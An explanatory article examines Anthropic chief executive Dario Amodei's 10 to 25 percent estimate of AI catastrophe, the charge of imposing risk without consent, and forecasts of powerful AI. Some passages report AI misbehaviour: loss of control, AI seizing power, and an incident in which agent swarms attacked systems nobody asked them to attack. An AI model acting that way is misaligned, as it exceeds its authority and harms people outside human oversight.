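# Anthropic leaders' estimates of AI catastrophe and the charge of imposing risk without consent

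## The question and the terms it turns on

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company whose leaders say that AI may end in disaster. It is one of the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome is the best known of several that people inside the company have given. Critics charge that it is wrong for anyone who believes such estimates to keep building AI, because doing so exposes everyone else to the danger without their consent. By September 2026 the charge had reached the general press, where Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reported it as coming from within the field.

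Defenders mostly respond that the risk should be compared with how dangerous the world would be if Anthropic did not exist and less careful companies did the work. It is hard to tell whether this answers the charge without knowing what outcome the 10 to 25 percent figure refers to and whose share of the danger is in dispute.

### The company

Seven people founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that they left at the end of 2020. By his account, the group had noticed that AI systems got better at all kinds of mental work when they had more computation and data. They expected the technology to matter enormously, and they did not think OpenAI's leadership was serious enough about building it well. Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer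 questions, write software and carry out tasks. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

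Anthropic's legal form is unusual for a company of its size. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the share sale, describes it as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and the public has no vote.

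Concern about AI risk is part of Anthropic's own account of why it exists. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) opens by saying that the founders expected AI to have effects rivaling those of the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. Its scenarios range from one in which existing safety methods are nearly good enough to one in which making very advanced AI safe is essentially impossible. In the latter case, the essay says, nobody should develop it, and the company should act as though it might be in that case until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. Anthropic had therefore accepted in writing, by March 2023, that developing very advanced AI would be wrong under some conditions.

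In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that the company "occupies a peculiar position" because it develops a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet". The bet depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, in which case it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front. Powerful AI here means AI that is better than Nobel-level experts in most fields and can work on its own in very many copies.

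### What kind of number this is

A figure such as 15 percent for an AI catastrophe is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly the speaker believes that it will happen. A measured frequency, by contrast, is a count of how often something has happened among many similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* mentions the chance that a radium atom decays within a year, roughly 0.0004. Physicists can check this figure because even a speck of radium contains an enormous number of atoms. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, even recommends treating the various notions of probability as separate subjects, each with its own mathematics.

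People often use personal probabilities when there are no past cases to count. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon gave him a 70 percent chance of survival. No one had done the operation before, so the number made sense only as a report of the surgeon's confidence, not as a frequency. A patient who hears such a number can at least refuse the operation.

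One traditional way to measure such a belief is through betting. A person who believes in an event to degree 15 percent should think 15 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. But Understanding Uncertainty notes that in many situations people have no inclination to bet. Betting works even less well for human extinction, because nobody could collect on the ticket.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe against the past. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. There is no such class for extinction through AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears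 on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas Groff (2023) is more willing to try. In *AI Reference Classes*, his starting estimate for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them.

If it rains on about three in ten of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, one has a reason to trust her forecast for tomorrow. But a good record on rain or elections need not carry over to AI, and it can hide a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasters, averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.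 To be 95 percent sure that F would get the better score, one would need on the order of a trillion forecasts from each. If G's floor were 10 percent, which is closer to the numbers in this dispute, the same calculation would give about two million.

Informed people disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Experts in forecasting gave a median of 0.38 percent. The participants gave these estimates after months of trying to persuade one another. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has himself offered a figure of 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* repeats that remark beside his figure.

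All this is a good reason to distrust the estimates as predictions. It weakens the moral charge less, because that charge starts from what the builders believe. A driver who thinks there is a one in ten chance that his brakes have failed should not drive past a school, even if he has no good basis for the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly limit their objection. They oppose using these forecasts to justify public policy, but allow that companies may find them helpful for private decisions.

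### Extinction, catastrophe and things going badly

These estimates are popularly called p(doom), and Axios points out that the meaning of "doom" varies with the speaker. Some mean the death of all humans, while others include the collapse of civilization or a future in which people no longer control their own society.

Extinction is the narrowest outcome. Catastrophe is wider and means civilization-scale harm, including extinction, permanent loss of control to AI, mass death through misuse, and lasting tyranny. Amodei's estimate concerns catastrophe. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists disasters he worries about from one of his essays: AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. The loose phrase "things going badly" is wider still and could cover a long spell of unemployment or a wave of fraud.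 The line between that and catastrophe is roughly the one Askell and Carlsmith draw when they write that humanity can make some errors in this transition but has to avoid irrecoverable ones. The match is only rough because humanity might recover from an engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions, which would still be a catastrophe.

Because each outcome contains the one before it, the probabilities can only rise as the terms widen:

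P(extinction) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(things go badly)

Two people can therefore give the same number and still disagree about the risk. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate that looks like the lower end of Amodei's. But it is more pessimistic than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, because it counts only disasters that kill everyone. Estimates may differ widely depending on which outcome they cover. Freitas Groff estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that AI systems will come to control the resources that humans now control, far above his range for extinction.

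A complete estimate also needs a time period and a condition. The chance of disaster by 2070 is different from the chance by 2100, and the overall chance of disaster is different from the chance if somebody builds AI far more capable than people. Many of the estimates in circulation have neither a period nor a condition.

### Total risk and marginal risk

Suppose five trucking firms send their trucks through a village, and the chance that a truck kills somebody there this year is 20 percent. That is the total risk, whoever causes it. Now take one of the firms away. If its loads disappear with it, the chance might fall to 17 percent, and then the firm was adding 3 percentage points. If a reckless newcomer picks up its contracts, the chance might rise to 24 percent, and the village was 4 points safer with the firm than without it. This difference is the firm's marginal risk:

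marginal risk = total risk with the firm − total risk without it

The difference can be negative even if the total is alarming and the firm's own trucks could still run over a child. It also includes the firm's effect on its rivals. If its fast deliveries push rivals to speed, their extra accidents count against it, and if rivals copy its brake inspections, the accidents avoided count in its favor. Nobody can observe the second term in the subtraction, which is the accidents the village would have had without the firm.

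Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is an estimate of the total risk from AI, while Anthropic's case for itself is about marginal risk, or how much the company changes that total. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that the founders thought their company could lower the overall danger from AI compared with a world without it. The two views are consistent, so quoting the total doesn't show that Anthropic makes things worse, but Amodei's assertion doesn't show that it makes things better either. He grants in the same essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which could make Anthropic's rivals more dangerous.

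Amodei also objects to the idea, suggested by the bare percentage, that the chance of disaster is fixed. Building AI, he writes, is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he had called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. His estimate is also odd because it covers an outcome that he has some power to change, just as the surgeon's 70 percent depended partly on the surgeon's own skill.

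### The charge in numbered form

Philosophers speak of risk imposition when someone acts in a way that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The charge against Anthropic is of this type, so it would stand even if everything turned out well. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Anthropic's leaders believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is large.
2. Building frontier AI adds to that chance.
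3. The people whom this exposes to the danger have not agreed to it.
4. Exposing people to such a risk requires their agreement, or else a benefit large enough to justify it.
5. Neither the agreement nor a large enough benefit is present.

Therefore Anthropic acts wrongly in building frontier AI.

The "or" in premise 4 joins two objections that critics often conflate. The strict objection from consent drops the clause about benefits, because it holds that no benefit makes up for failing to ask. The objection from expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) concerns the balance of harm and benefit and treats consent as secondary. Because premise 4 accepts either consent or a large enough benefit, its requirement is easier for the company to meet than a strict requirement of consent. Critics need all five premises, so a defender can answer the argument by refuting any one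 of them.

Premise 1 is disputed mainly by people who think the talk of danger is advertising. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, put the cynic's version of this objection to Amodei in their Council conversation. If the objection were right, Anthropic would be insincere rather than reckless, so it is of little use to the company as a defense. Other skeptics doubt the danger itself. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, whom Axios quotes, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. This doesn't affect premise 1, which is about what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it bears on premise 4 by denying that there is a risk big enough to need anyone's permission.

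Defenders who reply that other developers would be more dangerous are denying premise 2, provided that "adds to" refers to marginal risk. But "adds to" could also mean that a developer adds to the danger whenever its own systems could cause the catastrophe, whatever its rivals would have done. A defender who accepts that reading has to direct the reply at premise 5 instead and argue that the safer world is a benefit that justifies the exposure. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". If stopping is infeasible because others would carry on, that is a reason to doubt premise 2, and if it is undesirable because of what people would lose, that is a reason to doubt premise 5.

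A defender can deny premise 3 by arguing that elected governments have let the work proceed and that this amounts to agreement, or that people would agree if asked under fair conditions. The second argument broadens consent to include hypothetical as well as actual agreement. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that society must have a say in how people use the technology, which leaves open whether it has had one.

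Others reject the requirement in premise 4. Everyone who drives exposes strangers to some chance of death without asking them, and a rule against this would forbid most of ordinary life. Those who deny premise 5 point to AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he counts the loss of such gains as a harm of not building AI. He adds in the same essay that holding back may leave AI to authoritarian powers. That claim is about who else would build AI, so it depends on whether premise 2 is false.

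## Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent

Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent comes from a few spoken remarks, the earliest in 2023. In none of them did he give a calculation or a date by which the disaster might happen. He was answering a different question each time, and journalists paraphrased his answers, sometimes so loosely that they reported a different outcome from the one he had described.

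### The first figures

On July 10, 2023, at a Fortune conference in Deer Valley, Utah, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risks. Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* that Amodei sorted his worries by how soon they would arrive. Bias and misinformation were already here. In a couple of years, better models would let people do great harm in fields such as biology. Later still, systems that act on their own might become hard to stop, and the extreme form of that problem was existential risk. Kahn then asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but he saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong".

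It is unclear what "this" referred to. He had just described several kinds of harm, and Kahn's last question was about AI in general, so the remark probably covers more than existential risk. "10% or 20%" also sounds like a rough estimate rather than a calculated one.

The 10 to 25 percent range appeared three months later. The notes to The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which came out on October 6, list a chapter called "Probability of AI Catastrophe" but give no figure. The next day Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom, posted that "Dario Amodei's P(doom) is 10–25%", and PrivacyTools' list of such estimates cites his post. Given the dates, the range probably came from the podcast, but "P(doom)" is Shapira's label. The show's chapter heading referred to catastrophe, and a separate, earlier chapter covered whether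 AI will destroy humanity.

By June 2025 the press was presenting the range as an estimate of extinction risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, put Amodei's at 10 to 25 percent, and asked readers whether they would board a plane at those odds.

### The Axios summit of September 2025

Amodei gave his best-known answer on September 17, 2025, at an Axios summit in Washington. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked him for his p(doom) number. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well."

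The two numbers add up to 100, which, taken literally, leaves no room for a mixed future in which AI cures some diseases and wrecks some industries. Perhaps he left out mixed outcomes, as people on a stage often do, or perhaps he counts some of them as bad. But he is very unlikely to have meant only extinction by the bad outcome, because people could survive under a tyranny or in misery, and nobody would describe that as things going really, really well.

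Reporters disagreed about what he had estimated. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster" and included badly misused AI along with existential risks. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied the same figure to job losses and threats to security.

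The broader accounts fit the occasion better, since Amodei had also talked at length about jobs. If he was adding up loss of control, dangers to national security and mass unemployment, his estimate for extinction has to be below 25 percent, though he didn't indicate how far below. His estimate for catastrophe might also be below 25 percent, because mass unemployment alone would not count as a catastrophe.

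It is also unclear whether he had become more pessimistic since 2023. The 25 percent was the top of his old range, and he may have left off the bottom. On September 9, 2026, one Axios article gave his estimate as a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, while another, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), gave only the 25 percent.

### What he said in 2026

In February 2026 Amodei spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, he estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophic harm "if not properly regulated". The OECD labels this summary of a news article as AI-generated, so it is poor evidence that Amodei attached that condition, which appears in none of his other remarks. If he did, the estimate would apply only to the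 case where AI is not properly regulated.

The exchange that June is better documented. Emily Chang interviewed Amodei for Bloomberg's program The Circuit and, according to the transcript of *Inside Anthropic*, told him that he had given "roughly a 10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse". She asked whether something that Anthropic built could be the cause. He said he certainly hoped not. He attributed the probability to the technology itself and to the many countries and companies involved, with new companies ready to fill any void. He compared Anthropic to an airline that might be ten times safer than its competitors but still could not guarantee that its planes would never crash. Chang answered that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. He agreed that "25% is too high" and said Anthropic was trying to make the probability "much, much lower".

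Chang supplied both the number and the phrase "civilizational collapse". According to a summary published with the longer cut of the interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei also reaffirmed the range and added that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it. Accepting an interviewer's figure is a weaker commitment than volunteering one, but he had the chance to correct her. Earlier in the interview, he had complained about people who clip his remarks on jobs down to three seconds.

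| Date | Occasion and question | Words used | Figure | Time frame | Outcome covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2023 | Fortune conference: optimist or pessimist? (Oreskovic) | "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | 10 or 20% | None | AI going wrong, undefined |
| October 6, 2023 | The Logan Bartlett Show: chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe | Shapira's paraphrase of the next day | 10–25% | None | Catastrophe in the chapter title, "P(doom)" in the post |
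| September 17, 2025 | Summit in Washington: what is your p(doom)? (Axios) | "really, really badly" | 25% | None | Undefined; reports range from job losses to extinction |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi (OECD) | AI-generated summary | 10–25% | None | Catastrophic harm "if not properly regulated" |
| June 2026 | The Circuit: could Anthropic's own work be the cause? (*Inside Anthropic*) | "25% is too high" | 10–25%, stated by Chang | None | Civilizational collapse, in Chang's words |

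Amodei gives no time frame, so it is unclear who would bear the risk. A 25 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years would threaten nearly everyone now alive, while the same chance spread over two centuries would fall mostly on people not yet born. He expects powerful AI within a few years, which suggests that he means the near future, but he does not say so in any of these remarks.

### Figures from co-founders and others

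Benjamin Mann, another of the seven founders, appears less worried than Amodei. *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* records that in July 2025 he put the chance of an "X-risk [existential risk] or extremely bad outcome" between 0 and 10 percent, a range that overlaps with Amodei's only at 10 percent. But Mann was discussing alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and he warned that it would be too late to align the models once they reach superintelligence. Amodei also worries about misuse, in which AI does exactly what a terrorist or a dictator wants. Someone could therefore accept both ranges by attributing much of the difference to misuse.

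The best-known public list of p(doom) estimates has no entry for co-founders Jack Clark or Jared Kaplan. Clark joined Amodei on stage at the 2025 summit, but Axios reported no number from him. CBS News reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he saw more than a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans".

Outside the company, Geoffrey Hinton gives a range of 10 to 20 percent, which looks almost the same as Amodei's but is more alarming if Axios is right that Hinton means human extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that he put the existential threat at "more than 50 percent". That was his personal impression, and he gets the lower range by allowing for the opinions of people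 who disagree with him. Amodei has not specified whether his own range makes such an allowance. If it doesn't, Hinton is much more worried than Amodei, even though their usual figures are similar.

In June 2025, Axios reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier AI, had put the risk that AI could destroy the world as high as 20 percent. After releasing a new model that July, Musk said AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Amodei, who said "25% is too high", at least treats the number as a reason to do something.

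Unlike all of these estimates, those of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later headed safety at the US AI Safety Institute, are broken down by outcome. In 2023 figures quoted on the same companion site, he gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in some way within the same ten years. His estimate more than doubled for the broader outcome. Amodei has never broken his down, so there is no way to tell how much it would change.

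Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks estimates from people who lead or co-founded frontier developers as carrying a conflict of interest, while stressing that this is not an accusation of dishonesty. Readers can't correct for the conflict without knowing which way it biases the estimate. An executive might lower his number to calm investors and regulators, or raise it to make his product sound powerful.

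### What kind of forecast it is

On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares call it defeatist to give a single p(doom) instead of several probabilities that each assume a different response from society. A high number may come from someone who thinks the world mostly can't prevent disaster, or from someone who thinks it can but won't.

Amodei's range has the same ambiguity. It could be a forecast that accounts for the precautions he expects people to take, or an estimate of the risk if nobody does more than they are doing now. Some people suspect that it is hardly a forecast, and that he uses it to make an audience worry.

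Most of his remarks fit a forecast that counts likely precautions. He introduced the 2023 figure as an exception to his guess that things would go well, and in 2025 he gave a 75 percent chance to their going really, really well. That would be a strange thing to expect without further work on safety, coming from a man who writes that how people build AI "matters enormously". On this reading, the figure is an average over the ways people might behave:

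P(catastrophe) = P(care) × P(catastrophe | care) + P(carelessness) × P(catastrophe | carelessness)

Here "P(catastrophe | care)" is the chance of catastrophe if developers and governments act carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 1 percent and that it rises to 49 percent if they are careless. Someone who thinks care and carelessness are equally likely gets an overall estimate of 25 percent, while someone who puts the chance of care at about 81 percent gets 10 percent. They agree about how dangerous the technology is and differ only on how likely developers and governments are to act carefully.

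A few of Amodei's remarks make more sense if his estimate assumes that nobody takes further precautions. In 2023 he added that it was "incumbent on us" to make sure AI didn't go wrong, and in 2026 he talked of bringing the probability down. If the estimate already counted the precautions he expects, only better ones would lower it. The OECD's "if not properly regulated" would settle the matter if it were a quotation from him. On this reading, the danger after likely precautions is below 10 to 25 percent, and critics who quote the range overstate what he believes. But he could easily have told Chang this when she pressed him about the plane, and instead he agreed that the number was too high.

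The suspicion that Amodei only wants to alarm people is harder to test. He has denied a commercial motive, saying in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." The denial doesn't prove much, since he would make it whether or not it were true. Stronger evidence is that he keeps pairing the number with good news, which someone who only wanted to frighten people probably wouldn't do. In his January 2026 essay, he also criticized sensational voices in the debate for using the language of religion and science fiction.

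Still, the suspicion has some basis. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reported that Amodei, discussing job losses at the 2025 summit, said the outcome wasn't certain but was likely enough that Anthropic felt a need "to warn the world about it". He later told Chang that his forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs had always been meant as "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". The 25 percent may likewise express a sincere but rough belief that the danger is far above 1 percent and well below 50 percent.

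The figure's history also supports this reading. In June 2026 Amodei said he was "increasingly optimistic" that humanity would get through the transition, yet he let his 2023 range stand. A forecaster who kept his estimate up to date would probably have moved it a little.

People also disagree about whether alarming estimates do any good. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. On his view, frightening estimates might help prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people will instead take a high number to mean that nothing can be done. They also think that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting the field down. Amodei hasn't given an estimate for extinction, so that test can't yet be applied to him.

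Amodei most likely means the range as a rough forecast that accounts for the efforts he expects and covers a wide set of harms. That is precise enough for the first premise of the charge against Anthropic, which requires only that its leaders believe the chance of catastrophe is large.

### Dice with changeable odds

Amodei's essay of November 2026 contains no percentage for catastrophe. In a remark about dice, he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He says he reached this view before founding Anthropic, when he was deciding whether to work in the field at all, so he would already have held it when he gave each figure in the table. He explains there how he thinks about the odds and does not withdraw his earlier estimates.

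In his account, whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built AI may also help defend against carelessly built AI. He concludes that the risks will never be precisely zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

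A critic who takes 25 percent to be the risk of building AI under any conditions has misread the number. In the invented example, careful development carried a 1 percent risk, and the case against building AI would be much weaker if everyone could be relied on to take that care.

But Amodei's range is about the world he expects, and precautions reduce the risk only if someone takes them. A landlord who knows that the wiring in his building may start a fire can truthfully tell his tenants that an electrician could remove most of the danger in a week, but they will still sleep there tonight with the old wiring. If anything, his remark makes his position worse, because he could be blamed for failing to reduce the danger only if someone could have reduced it.

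Amodei could reply that Anthropic controls only part of the risk, since the "we" who can make the risks small includes every developer and every government that might restrain them. That is a fair point about Anthropic's share of the blame, but it is less reassuring about the total risk. He can promise less about the outcome the more it depends on other people's choices. He told Chang that the probability comes from there being so many countries and companies, which is the part of the problem that one company can do least about.

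The essay also includes a condition for stopping. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition depends on whether safe AI is possible, not on how likely a catastrophe is. A person can be certain that safe AI is possible and still see a 25 percent chance that people will fail to achieve it. As he worded the promise, his estimate could rise to 50 percent without obliging Anthropic to stop, provided he thought the failures were avoidable.

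## Forecasts of powerful AI within a few years

Amodei has given several dates for the technology that could cause a catastrophe, but none for a catastrophe itself. Since 2024 he and Anthropic have said that powerful AI may be only a year or two away, usually adding that it could take longer. The dates matter to the charge against Anthropic because there is far less time to ask anyone's permission if the danger is three years away than if it is thirty.

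### What counts as powerful AI

The definition dates from October 2024, when Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described the benefits he hoped for from AI. He had in mind a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything a person working remotely uses, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it does so more skillfully than the most capable people.
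- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking questions where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

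The standard for powerful AI has changed since then. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) required only that an AI match Nobel winners, and did not include the millions of fast copies in its criteria. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei described AI that is "better than humans at everything", a higher standard than either earlier one. The same AI system could therefore meet one of the company's forecasts but not another.

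### The forecasts in order

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though he also saw ways it could take much longer. In February 2025, after an AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said that AI would amount to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

In its March 6 submission to the White House, Anthropic expected that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also stated without qualification that it "will be built during this Administration". That administration ends in January 2029, so the outer limit had moved almost two years closer within weeks. On its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It credited this forecast to Amodei's essay, where he had said only that such a date was possible.

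Amodei was more careful. When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him about his short timeline in July 2025, he said it was "very hard to predict", according to a transcript in The Singju Post.

The moderator at Davos asked him whether he stood by 2026 or 2027. In the transcript, Versolexis' *The Day After AGI* (2026), he replied that he didn't think the date would turn out to be "that far off". He expected that in 6 to 12 months AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. AI that is good at programming and research would then help build its successor, which would help build the next one, with less and less human work. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement. He granted that AI can't speed up every part of it, since somebody still has to manufacture the chips and training a model takes time. He thought it could take a few years, but hardly longer.

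Later that month, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation on its own. He saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few.

In a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he thought a country of geniuses was one year away and not ten. Amodei said he was 90 percent sure it would arrive within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check. Later in the interview, he said it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three, but called this a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing".

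In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, by which AI improves as developers use more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. He also worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

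### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

AI has met parts of the definition. In January, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and they have since solved some of the most famous ones. By June, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Copies can also work together and act on the internet. Amodei's September essay describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group.

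Long tasks are harder to judge. Amodei noted in January that the nonprofit evaluator METR had found Claude Opus 4.5 able to do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, reported in August that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to do about twelve hours of work by December and forty hours, a full work week, around the end of 2027, or sooner if progress has sped up as much as Amodei thinks. But the definition presumably requires better than 50 percent reliability, since an employee who failed at half of his assignments would soon lose his job.

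Other parts of it are unmet or not yet due. Amodei tied the millions of copies to the size of the computing clusters he projected for about 2027. AI is strong in mathematics and programming, but that falls short of outdoing Nobel winners in most fields. He told Patel that his remaining doubts were about work such as writing a novel or making a discovery on the scale of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Powerful AI has therefore not arrived by his own definition. He appears to agree, since in September he hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability".

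His record on narrower forecasts is mixed. By his account, he predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. This came true at Anthropic, where Axios reported the same share in January 2026, but he claimed it came true only in "some places" elsewhere. He admitted that the share of lines written by AI is a weak measure of progress, because engineers do much more than write code. His Davos forecast about all of an engineer's work runs until January 2027. When he wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen", he was describing something well short of AI that builds its successor alone.

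In October 2024 the earliest date forecast for powerful AI was 2026. By June 2026 it was the middle of 2027, so the date had slipped by about a year and a half in twenty months. A critic can fairly object that the date keeps moving later. But "as early as" gives only the earliest date in a range, so a later arrival wouldn't refute the forecast. The website's forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" is easier to refute, and has only a few months left to come true.

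Amodei told Patel in February that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin of error is as large as a forecast of one to two years. By September he seems to have been surprised by how fast progress was. A video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) presents him as saying that he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress.

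### Less time to ask

If powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, it will come two years after Amodei's June essay. He wrote in the essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that in this time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. He thought governments' first steps were already at least a year behind. He compared this with the seven to eight years a new drug typically spends in the regulatory pipeline. At that pace, a drug that entered the pipeline when he published his first forecast would still be there in 2031.

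Elections are slow too. If powerful AI arrives during the present administration, as Anthropic told the White House it would, the winner of the next presidential election will take office after it has arrived. American voters could still express a view through Congress, but most of the people exposed to the danger cannot vote in the United States.

In Anthropic's defense, it has been announcing these dates since 2024, and a government that doesn't act on a warning is partly responsible for the lost time. But Anthropic also helps determine how soon powerful AI arrives, so it can't treat the date as entirely outside its control. At Davos, Amodei said he would prefer to have five to ten years, and he blamed rival countries for the shorter timeline.

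### From total risk to yearly risk

Short dates also concentrate the danger. To see by how much, take a total probability P spread evenly over n years, so that the chance of catastrophe is the same in each year that the world reaches safely. The yearly risk is then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If the risk is the same each year, a 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.9, and its tenth root, about 0.9895, is the chance of getting through any one of them. By the same method, a 25 percent risk over three years is about 9.1 percent a year, because the cube root of 0.75 is about 0.909. Dividing 25 by 3 gives 8.3, which is a little low because the world faces the second year's risk only if it survives the first.

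| Total risk | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% a year | 1.05% a year | 0.35% a year |
| 25% | 9.1% a year | 2.8% a year | 0.95% a year |

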